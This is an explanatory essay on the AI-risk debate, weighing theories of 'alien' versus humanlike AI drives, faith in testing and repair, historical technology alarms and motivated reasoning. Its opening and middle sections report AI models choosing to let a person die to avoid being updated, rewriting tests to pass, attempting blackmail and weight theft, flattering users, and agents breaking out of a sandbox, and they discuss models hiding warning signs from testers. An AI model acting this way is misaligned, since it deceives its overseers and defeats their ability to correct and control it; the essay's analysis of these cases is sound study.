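- In a scenario invented by Anthropic, nine of ten models chose to let a person die, or at least acted out that choice, to avoid being updated.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, for instance by rewriting the tests that its code was supposed to pass.
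- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, and in some cases suicide.

They say the list looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues call every item on it distinctly human, arguing that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a person. They add that such behavior is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

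Both readings are hard to support from this incident because these models learned to write from human text. A system with thoroughly alien goals would still misbehave in human words, using schemes that people have written about. A system with humanlike motives would sometimes do strange things because its situation is so unlike ours. If blackmail is about equally likely under either theory, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the incident shows that the model did something harmful but not why.

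The same page of the supplement gives stranger examples that Barnett and colleagues do not discuss. Conversations between two models drift into gibberish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing the video game Minecraft, repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them. S.K. adds that GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it online. It is hard to find a human motive for the spirals. But the gibberish may be only a malfunction, and an example supports the theory only if it shows a goal that the system would pursue when it could.

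Yudkowsky and Soares should not get much credit just because AI cheats. Another commenter under the reposted essay pointed out that researchers had seen programs exploit badly designed rewards well before Yudkowsky began writing about friendly AI. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving toward a target but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles. If everyone in the field already expected such behavior, more examples of it cannot be evidence for one side over the other.

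#### Whether you get what you train for

The two labels reflect a disagreement about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradient descent to evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce but produced creatures who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison is bad, because evolution can only change genes, which don't store what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly. They think gradient descent is closer to the way a person learns, and that "you do get what you train for". For example, someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will almost certainly come to condemn it too.

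S.K. answers that many societies have condemned sex outside marriage just as firmly, with less success. A forum commenter objects to the claim about control, arguing that developers may be able to change every number in a network, but in practice they choose a fairly simple scoring rule and see what comes out.

The flattering version of ChatGPT shows how the two sides can argue from different facts about the same case. In S.K.'s account, the training rewarded answers that pleased users, and the model learned to please them, although OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid flattery. Barnett and colleagues can point out that OpenAI got the behavior it trained for. Yudkowsky and Soares, who distinguish between what programmers imagine they are asking for and what a system is trained to do, can point out that OpenAI did not get the behavior it wanted.

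Differences between models suggest that flattery depends heavily on training. S.K. cites a test called Spiral Bench in which Kimi K2, whose training relied on checkable tasks and self-criticism instead of users' approval, flattered people least. The next best model flattered them more than twice as often. If flattery depends this much on what developers reward, they can probably reduce it by rewarding something else. However, the benchmark used Kimi K2 itself as the judge, which weakens the evidence.

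#### Observations that could separate the readings

An experiment on why models cheat would be more informative than another list of incidents. A person who cheats to avoid failing usually cheats less when failure has no consequences. If a model cheats for a similar reason, telling it that an honest failure is acceptable should greatly reduce its cheating. The message should have little effect if training has instead given the model a narrow drive to make tests pass. Each side could write down how much cheating it expects before anyone runs the experiment, which would also address the complaint that people fit their theories to the data afterward.

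Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, quoted in the supplement, already contains a hint of this kind. The model generally preferred to protect itself by ethical means. When testers left it no ethical option and told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, it sometimes turned to blackmail or tried to steal its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. A frightened person might behave similarly. Anthropic also wrote that such extreme actions were rare in the final version but more common than in earlier models, which counts against the expectation that each new model will behave better.

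The trigger for bad behavior also matters. Barnett and colleagues discount jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model break its rules, because a future superintelligence might not face a stream of inputs chosen to make it misbehave. S.K. replies that nobody was attacking Grok when it became "MechaHitler". In S.K.'s account, an xAI employee had only added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Few people would respond to that instruction by calling themselves Hitler. Grok's response is some evidence for the alien reading, or at least against the idea that a model's motives are as stable as a person's.

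The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits both theories so far. It happened on a real company's systems, so nobody can dismiss it as staged by researchers. Human hackers also break into companies, so the act alone does not show whether the agents' drives were alien. The agents' later behavior could reveal more if OpenAI publishes enough about it. A better sandbox will reduce successful escapes whatever the agents' drives are. If the agents also stop trying to escape once the task no longer seems to call for it, the break-in was probably a crude way of getting a job done. If they keep looking for ways out when escape does nothing for the task, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's theory.

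Even a clear answer would not settle how dangerous AI is. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favor making humans more intelligent, should also accept superintelligent machines that are morally similar to humans. S.K. replies that if AI has human drives, aligning it may be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis. Several forum commenters agreed that even a human with far more power than everyone else would be frightening.

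Alien drives are not necessarily fatal either. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* treats the worry as serious but less troubling for systems of intermediate ability. These systems need to behave well in the situations they will actually face, including when helping with safety research, but they do not need long-term goals that would remain safe if pursued as hard as possible.

### What would refute faith in testing and repair

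Barnett and colleagues think people can make AI safe in the ordinary way, by releasing a version, finding its faults and fixing them in the next. Their evidence is that language models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 without any single breakthrough in alignment.

It is hard to say what would count against this belief. The method counts as a success if testers find no faults, and also if they find some and repair them. Even the Hugging Face break-in can be described as a useful lesson. Only a failure too large to repair would plainly refute the belief, and such a failure would also prove Yudkowsky and Soares right.

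Weaker versions can be tested. According to the supplement, by 2025 skilled users were finding jailbreaks within hours of almost every release, and no company had prevented them. This refutes the claim that testing and repair remove every known kind of fault, but Barnett and colleagues' argument depends only on the claim that the method keeps the harm tolerable. To test that, they would have to say in advance how much harm, by what date, would change their minds.

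Anthropic has come closer to doing so. Its researchers describe a plan called Bumpers, in which they look for signs of misalignment, repair the training and repeat until the system appears well aligned. They keep monitoring it after release and resume repairs if serious warning signs appear. They hypothesize that this will probably succeed after "a reasonably small number of iterations". If they keep failing in consistent ways, they intend to change plans and try to explain why alignment seems intractable.

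That is a condition for giving up, but "reasonably small" is vague. A stricter version would set a numerical threshold, for example by treating the plan as a failure if the fifth round of testing finds as many serious faults as the first. Even then, success would be ambiguous, since warning signs may disappear either because the model has improved or because it has learned to hide them.

Yudkowsky and Soares's deeper objection is that success on weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. They compare relying on it to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Barnett and colleagues answer that no sharp line separates weak systems from strong ones. Microsoft, for instance, is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it can't take over the world. They argue that AI will pass through the same middle ground, where people will be able to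 correct it. Kraus also sees no clear reason to expect a sharp divide.

A commenter under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replied that continuous progress "does not change the need to generalize" from one end to the other. There will be a first system that could win if it tried, however small the steps are, but their size still matters. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, the final safe test takes place under conditions very close to the dangerous ones, so engineers learn more from it than they would from testing a much weaker system.

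Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would be easier to test if they said which ability marks the point of no return. The closest their book comes is a fictional story about an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training. Kraus noted this a year before Claude and Alpöge solved it. If the book had named that ability as the point of no return, its theory would now look wrong. The story is not a forecast, and Sable, unlike Claude, did not need a mathematician to guide it for months, so Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that the real danger lies further on. But a theory that allows the point of no return to move after each advance is open to the complaint that Barnett and colleagues make.

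Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people could recognize a solution to the alignment problem. They write in the supplement's page *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that humans "simply can’t tell" which proposed solutions are right. Lean could check the Riemann proof because mathematicians had stated exactly what it was supposed to prove, but nobody has an exact statement of what makes an AI safe. If people cannot judge any proposed solution, however, no result before superintelligence could reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, and their view would be as hard to disprove as the faith in repair.

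One experiment would bear directly on the number the two sides dispute. A company could deliberately train a hidden fault into a model, such as a tendency to sabotage certain work, and ask a separate team to find it without telling them what it was. Suppose such teams detect 90% of planted faults. They would then have only a 10% chance of missing a fault of that kind in a new model, so a clean result would lower an estimated 20% chance that the model has one to about 2%. If the teams detect only 20%, a clean result would lower the estimate only to about 17%. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves, and a much more capable model might hide its faults better. Repeating the experiment on each new generation would show whether detection was getting better or worse as models improved.

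## Hopes and fears about earlier technologies

People who can't test a prediction about AI directly often turn to history. At a panel in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said she wasn't worried about existential risk because people had once expected earlier inventions, including trains and electricity, to end the world. Critics of the industry point out that its promoters have been announcing thinking machines since the 1950s. Both arguments rely on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Their strength depends on how accurately they describe past predictions and how well they choose their cases.

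### How promises become obligations

The sociology of expectations studies how predictions about technology affect people before anyone knows whether the predictions are true. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defines expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". The field's best-known idea, that promises turn into requirements, comes from Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993).

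Suppose a chemist says that a new material could double the range of electric cars. A ministry sets up a research program with milestones that the chemist must meet to keep the grant. Carmakers invest too, because the claim might be true, and if it is, arriving late would ruin them. Their investment then persuades others. By this stage people have to act as if the claim were true, whether or not they believe it.

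Forecasts sometimes come true because people act on them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Chip companies came to treat his forecast, known as Moore's law, as a schedule, and from the 1990s they published joint roadmaps of what suppliers would have to deliver to keep to it. Moore's law lasted for decades partly because thousands of engineers were working to meet it.

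Biology was a greater obstacle to xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, which Brown and Michael (2003) studied in *A Sociology of Expectations*. In the early 1990s, genetic engineering seemed about to stop the human immune system from rejecting pig organs, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Brown and Michael read documents going back two decades or more, interviewed researchers, surgeons and officials, and held focus groups with members of the public. By the time of the interviews, the people who had shared the excitement found it naive. One researcher recalled heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig heart at 50.

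The interviewees agreed that the early hopes had been too high, but they drew different lessons for embryonic stem cells, which had become the next great hope. A kidney surgeon expected fewer obstacles because stem cells, unlike putting a pig's kidney into a person, did not go against basic biology. A researcher at the Roslin Institute, known for its work on cloning, expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls". He added that gene therapy had "died pretty much a death".

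The researcher was right that stem cells would be slow, but wrong about gene therapy. Regulators have since approved several gene therapies, including one for sickle cell disease in 2023. He had allowed that xenotransplantation might return in a "phase two", and since 2024 surgeons have put kidneys from gene-edited pigs into living patients. Brown and Michael would have drawn a different lesson if they had ended their story at a different date.

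They also warn of circular reasoning in the common claim that every technology starts with inflated hopes and then disappoints. If people judge how young a technology is by how inflated the hopes for it are, they will find this pattern whatever happens.

The field's evidence is mostly case studies like this one, which show how promises attract money but not how often they fail. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, considers early hype "often vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". That is probably right, but scholars of hype choose to study fields that had a lot of it. Brown and Michael give one good reason to expect exaggeration: entrepreneurs profit as soon as a promise raises the share price, while investors and patients suffer most of the harm if it fails years later.

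### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) describes three groups at increasing distance from the production of knowledge about a technology. The people who produce the knowledge have some doubts, because they have seen how the tests and calculations are done. People who use the technology or are committed to it, but don't produce the knowledge, have the fewest doubts. Opponents and supporters of a rival technology have the most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the dip at the committed users is the trough. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to expect the people who know a technology best to trust it most and the ignorant to fear it.

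MacKenzie developed the idea from his research on the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California toward an atoll in the Pacific. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, through different weather and a slightly different gravitational field. Guidance engineers could calculate the effect of those differences but could not test their calculations by experiment. Some outsiders doubted the missiles far more, including Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, who favored bombers and made the missiles' reliability a campaign issue.

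Goldwater's case also shows a weakness in the theory. A post on a reading group's blog, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the graph treats distance from the work as a single scale, although people's doubts also depended on which branch of the military they belonged to and whether they were running for office. The objection is sound because, if politics decides who counts as an opponent, we should expect opponents to express the most doubt.

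Brown and Michael found that scientists who are cautious in the laboratory can be very confident when raising money. They suggest that these scientists play two roles, and that as entrepreneurs they are users of the knowledge they produce as researchers. This is plausible, but it makes the trough theory hard to refute, because the theory now fits both confident and doubtful scientists. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both build AI and sell it, so the theory makes no clear prediction about them. It is most useful as a reminder to ask how a confident person got their information.

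### Criti-hype

In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology and presents them as dangers. One of his targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that warned that social media companies could steer people's behavior almost at will, a power those companies would like advertisers to believe they have.

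Vinsel gave examples of this mistake but did not count how often critics make it. In 2024, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that academics who denounce the harms of technology tend to study the latest hyped inventions, which harm hardly anyone because few people use them yet.

Karpf's *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies* applied the idea to the 2023 open letter, signed by Marcus among others, that asked for a pause. Karpf supported a pause, but he thought the letter's warning that general AI was close served as advertising for the companies it criticized. As in his reply to Newton, he worried more about institutions adopting tools that don't work. His examples included the automated welfare systems that American states bought to save money. These systems made poor decisions from poor data, and the public couldn't see the reasons. He also described a student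 who hated the software company Palantir both because its surveillance tools were so powerful and because they were so bad. Karpf pressed the student to decide which he meant, since the two complaints require different evidence and remedies.

The charge of criti-hype is fair only when the promoters are wrong. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. To give that warning, he had to accept a speculative claim about a technology that did not yet exist. Six years later two atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Karpf's complaint about the pause letter likewise depends on his judgment in 2023 that general AI was not close. Part of his evidence was that Google's chatbot had invented a book with the same title as one of his, which is weak evidence about the models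 of late 2026. The welfare systems are still a good example of his other point.

### Railways and electricity

People feared that trains would hurt them, but nobody seems to have found a serious prediction that trains would end the world. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting and speed could injure the brain, newspapers ran stories of passengers who went mad in the carriage, and some by-laws assigned "insane persons" to separate compartments. Lists of bad predictions often include the claim that the science writer Dionysius Lardner thought passengers on fast trains would suffocate, usually without a citation to his writing.

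Crashes were a real danger of early rail travel, unlike railway madness, which was imaginary. In 1842 a train from Versailles derailed and caught fire, killing more than 50 people, many of them trapped because the railway locked its carriage doors. Railways grew safer as engineers and governments introduced better brakes, signals and rules.

Hopes for the railways were at least as extravagant as the fears. In the British railway mania of the 1840s, investors poured money into new lines until share prices collapsed. Companies never built about a third of the railways that Parliament had authorized. Shareholders were disappointed, but the lines that were built transformed Britain and became much of its permanent network.

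Electricity also raised local fears at first, several of them justified. In October 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire above a Manhattan street and died in front of a crowd. His body smoldered in the wires for most of an hour. New Yorkers demanded that the companies put their wires underground. Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, campaigned to have his competitors' alternating current banned as too dangerous. His laboratory helped an ally electrocute dogs, calves and a horse to demonstrate the danger.

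Edison was right that high-voltage alternating current could kill. But transformers could raise its voltage to send it long distances and lower it again for homes, which made it much cheaper to distribute, and insulation and safety rules reduced the danger to a level people accepted. Edison had expertise, sincere fears and a large financial interest, and New Yorkers could not have judged whether the wires were safe from knowing about that interest.

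### Nuclear power

In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and soon afterward thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that trigger more reactions. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in Chicago in 1942.

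The next famous prediction erred in the other direction. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would probably enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also predicted longer lives and an end to famine. Strauss didn't say what kind of reactor he meant, and historians disagree about whether he had fission or fusion in mind, though people usually quote the phrase as a promise about the reactors of the time. Fusion still doesn't supply anyone's electricity. Strauss was a promoter expressing a hope, and many engineers expected atomic power to cost about as much as coal.

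His commission's later forecasts were specific enough to check. In the early 1970s it expected about 1,000 reactors in the United States by 2000, and there were about 100. Construction costs had risen and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than expected. The physics was the same in France, which came to get about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors. Joly and Le Renard (2021), who compare four cases of technological promise, argue that promises help make a new technology seem necessary. This fits France better than the United States, where utilities canceled dozens of reactors that had once seemed necessary.

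Whether nuclear power was a false alarm depends on whose fears are meant. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people, but considered such an accident very unlikely. In 1986 the explosion at Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and a later United Nations study projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed. The engineers' estimate of the worst case was therefore about the right size. Many members of the public feared far worse, and coal has killed many more people per unit of electricity.

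### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things by positioning reactive molecules one at a time. They could make almost anything the laws of chemistry allow, including copies of themselves. Drexler hoped they would cure diseases and make goods nearly free. He also warned that runaway copies might consume the living world, a disaster that became known as "gray goo".

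His warning began with simple arithmetic. If an assembler takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy does the same, the number after *t* seconds is:

number of assemblers = 2^(*t*/1,000)

After ten hours there would be 2³⁶ assemblers, or about 69 billion. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that someone can build the first assembler and that the copies never run short of energy or raw materials.

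Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that nobody could build a molecular assembler, a machine that would make things by positioning individual atoms. He reasoned that a chemical reaction depends on the positions of perhaps a dozen atoms, and an assembler would need a tiny finger to control each one. The fingers would be too fat to fit because they would be made of atoms too. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

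Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, work without them, so Smalley's argument would rule out something that exists. When the two debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water, which limits them to what life can make, and asked how one would produce steel or a computer chip. Drexler said that his machines would work without water and guide reactions by mechanical force. Smalley thought that force alone could not make most reactions produce the intended result. He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

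Drexler did not show how to make an assembler, but Smalley did not show that it was impossible either. A 2006 report by the US National Research Council, requested by Congress, found that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve, and it recommended experiments. Two decades later, neither general-purpose assemblers nor gray goo exist. Drexler had written in 2004 that molecular factories would not need machines that roam and copy themselves.

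The American government spent billions on research under his word, "nanotechnology", but not on his design. Most of the money went to new materials and to chemistry of the kind Smalley practiced. Exaggeration continued in this research too. *The rise and fall of promises* (Gaillard and Hachana, 2025) counts the blood-testing company Theranos among the scandals of nanoscience and blames them on continual overpromising.

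Drexler's case shows that a careful argument that breaks no known law of physics can still lead to nothing for 40 years. It also shows that an eminent chemist can be right about the outcome even when his argument doesn't address what Drexler proposed. Believers in assemblers can add that hardly anyone tried to build one, so the theory has never been properly tested.

### Artificial intelligence from 1957 to 1973

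In November 1957 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon told an audience of operations researchers that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". He had some evidence. The year before, he and Allen Newell had built a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. The published version of the talk, which appeared under both names in 1958, made four predictions for the next ten years:

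| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, though not for the title |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s, in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics find to have considerable aesthetic value | Not by 1967, and critics have no agreed standard for judging it |
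| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or statements about them | This has not happened, though computer models of the mind are common |

None of the four predictions came true on time. The two that are easiest to check came true about 30 years late, and by 2026 AI had far surpassed both. In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". They could not do so by 1985, and Epoch AI's tests of office work suggest that they still can't. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

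Minsky's most notorious prediction comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, which quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. He later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him, so the 1967 sentence, which he published himself, is better evidence of what he thought.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these hopes in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He saw early success followed by stagnation in game playing, translation and problem solving. He compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon. He argued that people notice what matters in a situation without first checking everything that doesn't, and that programs that follow explicit rules would not be able to do this.

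Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1967 a program from Minsky's laboratory beat him, which delighted people in the field. He protested, correctly, that he had been describing the programs of 1965, but his opponents remembered the remark as a prediction that machines would never play well.

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He found that no part of the field had produced the "major impact that was then promised". His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking *n* moves ahead, counting each player's turn separately, means examining up to 35ⁿ positions. That is about 1.5 million positions for four moves and more than two trillion for eight. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore become impractical on a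 slightly larger one. John McCarthy, who had named the field, debated Lighthill on television that year and replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the start and were looking for ways around it.

British funding fell sharply after the report, and American military support also shrank in the 1970s. British researchers who had lost their grants could not do the work that might have proved Lighthill wrong. This was the sociologists' cycle in reverse. Brown and Michael observe that a skeptical forecast also changes what people do, because it helps keep a new technology from gaining allies.

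The certainty trough fits this episode badly, because Simon and Minsky were as close to the work as anyone and were also the most confident. Brown and Michael could say that Simon and Minsky were speaking as promoters, but a listener in 1957 could not have used the theory to tell whether Simon was speaking as one.

Dreyfus and Lighthill were right about the next two decades. Dreyfus's arguments about what computers could ever do have held up less well, since programs now converse, translate and prove theorems. His defenders can say that today's systems learn from examples instead of following written rules, which is roughly the change he thought necessary. But these systems still run on the same kind of digital computer. Simon's dates had proved badly wrong by 1967, but it was also a mistake to conclude from this that such machines would never be built.

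### What the record of alarms can support

These cases count against Guo's version of history. People feared injury, madness, electrocution and radiation, and some of them were right. In the nineteenth century, hardly anyone with relevant knowledge claimed that a new machine would kill everybody, so there is no long list of failed expert predictions of extinction.

The lists that do exist are unreliable, because people remember alarms and promises selectively. Foolish predictions make better stories than sensible ones, and a warning that people act on may later look foolish. Before 2000, many programs stored years as two digits and would have read the new year as 1900. Programmers spent much of the 1990s fixing them, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and very little went wrong when the date changed. Many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary, although the repairs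 had removed real faults. But Italy and other countries that prepared late and spent far less also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. Such comparisons are the best way to tell a prevented disaster from an imaginary one, but most cases don't allow them.

Other warnings were right but were ignored. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and others told the US government that adding lead to gasoline would poison the public. The companies that made the lead additive denied this, and drivers burned leaded gasoline for most of the century. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

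Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms about health or the environment for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They judged only four to be genuine false alarms. These figures don't establish the true rate of false alarms, because the science was still unsettled in many of the other cases and the agency favors precaution. They do show that a warning's reputation as a false alarm is poor evidence that it was false.

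Predictions of extinction are also hard to test against history because only survivors can look back on it. Suppose ten past technologies had each had a 10% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have had about a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and any survivors would see the same record of ten false alarms as if the technologies had been perfectly safe. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this, but the problem doesn't apply to smaller disasters, which leave people to count them. Smaller disasters have repeatedly shown that engineers can misjudge a danger, but they have been rare enough to show that engineers often learn to control it.

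The choice of comparison matters more than any of these corrections. Someone who compares AI with every invention that frightened people might start with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Someone who compares it only with technologies whose leading developers warned of mass death might start at 1 in 10. Nuclear weapons would be first on that short list, having killed well over 100,000 people and come close to killing far more. If both people then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the first will arrive at about 1% and the second at about 53%. They can't tell from history which list AI belongs on, because that depends on what AI can do and whether people can control it, which is what they disagree about.

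Evidence about the technology itself can make the choice of historical comparison unimportant. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued in Hawaii to stop it, claiming that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists who reviewed its safety pointed out that the Earth had survived billions of years of cosmic rays, which often struck it with more energy than the collider could produce. They did not rely on the history of false alarms. There is no comparable natural evidence about machines more intelligent than people.

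## Motivated reasoning about AI

When history offers several comparisons and none is clearly right, people may choose the one they find most agreeable. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants. Nearly every group in the AI debate accuses its opponents of it. Experiments show that people do reason this way. It is much harder to show that a particular person is doing so, and harder still to tell from that whether the person is wrong.

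### How wishes affect beliefs

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. Their wishes influence which memories and rules of inference come to mind while they build it. They feel objective because they don't notice what they failed to recall. If they can't find enough support, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

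In experiments that Kunda reviews, researchers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. People in the first group recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. But natural extraverts in both groups described themselves as more extraverted than natural introverts did. Wanting to have the desirable trait changed people's self-descriptions only as far as they could find memories to support the change.

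Many findings that seem to show motivated reasoning can also be explained by what people already believed. A 1965 study found that the US Surgeon General's report on smoking persuaded smokers less than nonsmokers. The smokers may have wanted the report to be wrong, or they may have already believed that smoking was fairly safe, which would also help explain why they smoked.

To separate the two explanations, Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as the women. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health risks as mild, which gave heavy consumers less reason to resist it.

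People's wishes influence their answers more when a question is vague. Most people rate themselves above average on many traits, and one study found that they do so more for ambiguous traits such as sensitivity, which each person can define to suit themselves. When researchers supplied a specific definition, people flattered themselves less. "AGI" is at least as ambiguous as "sensitivity", so an investor and a worried programmer can each choose a definition that gives the answer they prefer.

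Kunda also reviews ways to reduce bias. People reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgments to others, but in two studies this worked only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to. Expecting to justify a judgment doesn't always reduce bias, since people who try harder with a faulty method may only apply it more thoroughly.

### Kahan's experiment and its replications

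People in the AI debate are mostly well educated and good with numbers, and a famous experiment suggested that this could make matters worse. In Kahan, Dawson and colleagues' *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, 1,111 American adults took a test of numeracy, or skill with numbers, and then interpreted the results of an invented study. For some, the study was about whether a skin cream cured rashes. For others, it was about whether banning people from carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the problem with these numbers:

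| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In one version of a table that Kahan and colleagues used, crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with gun control (75%) and in 107 of 128 cities without it (84%), so the cities with gun control did better. Gun control still looks harmful at a glance, because crime rose in far more of the cities that had it. They randomly swapped the column headings, so that the correct answer pleased liberals in one version and conservatives in the other.

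Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream versions, more numerate people did better whatever their politics. In the gun versions, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people did the harder calculation mainly when they disliked the easy answer.

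Kahan and colleagues explained this by the consequences of a mistake. An ordinary citizen who is wrong about gun control will hardly change the crime rate, but one who disagrees with friends and colleagues on a divisive subject may lose their trust. Kahan and colleagues thought that few factual questions become signs of group loyalty in this way.

The claim about numeracy has not held up well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent team that reproduced the finding, six that failed to and three that got mixed results. In one of the failed attempts, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar problems about the pandemic and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

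Kahan objected to some of these attempts. In emails reprinted in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he complained that one team had used a different design and a sample with a different range of numeracy and political views. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. Their 2,355 participants each considered one of five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics.

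Politics still affects how people read a table of numbers, but the best evidence is against the idea that cleverness makes them more biased. Kahan's experiment is therefore not a good reason to dismiss AI researchers as too clever to be objective, though it doesn't show that they are free of bias either. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan pointed to research in which expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether they liked its conclusion.

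### The motives people allege

The most common accusation concerns money. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, Freddie deBoer, a writer and critic of AI hype, complains that journalists rely on chief executives and on academics who nearly all have some financial stake in AI. He also accuses Altman of weakening the definition of AGI to protect share prices. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that corporations use AI hype to justify taking people's data and making their jobs worse. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, a *Fortune* article claimed that companies exaggerate AI's role in ordinary layoffs to appeal to investors.

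Some of these accusations are about salesmanship rather than motivated reasoning. An executive who blames AI for layoffs he knows have another cause is misleading investors. If he has persuaded himself that AI was the cause, he is reasoning as Kunda describes. He may mislead listeners either way, but asking for his private opinion would help only in the first case.

deBoer thinks the deeper motives are emotional. He sees a wish to escape from ordinary life, with its commutes and student loans and eventually old age and death. He adds that people are inclined to think they live in the most important period of history simply because they are in it. His example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who, at the end of a careful essay on screening embryos for disease, wondered whether anyone would still be growing old and getting diabetes in 2070.

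The wish to be saved explains hope about AI better than it explains fear, since few people want to believe that a machine will kill them. To explain the fear, Bender and Hanna suggest that talk about the probability of doom lets powerful people see themselves as heroes saving humanity while they ignore harms to others. As an example of such harm, they mention Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his photograph to a thief's.

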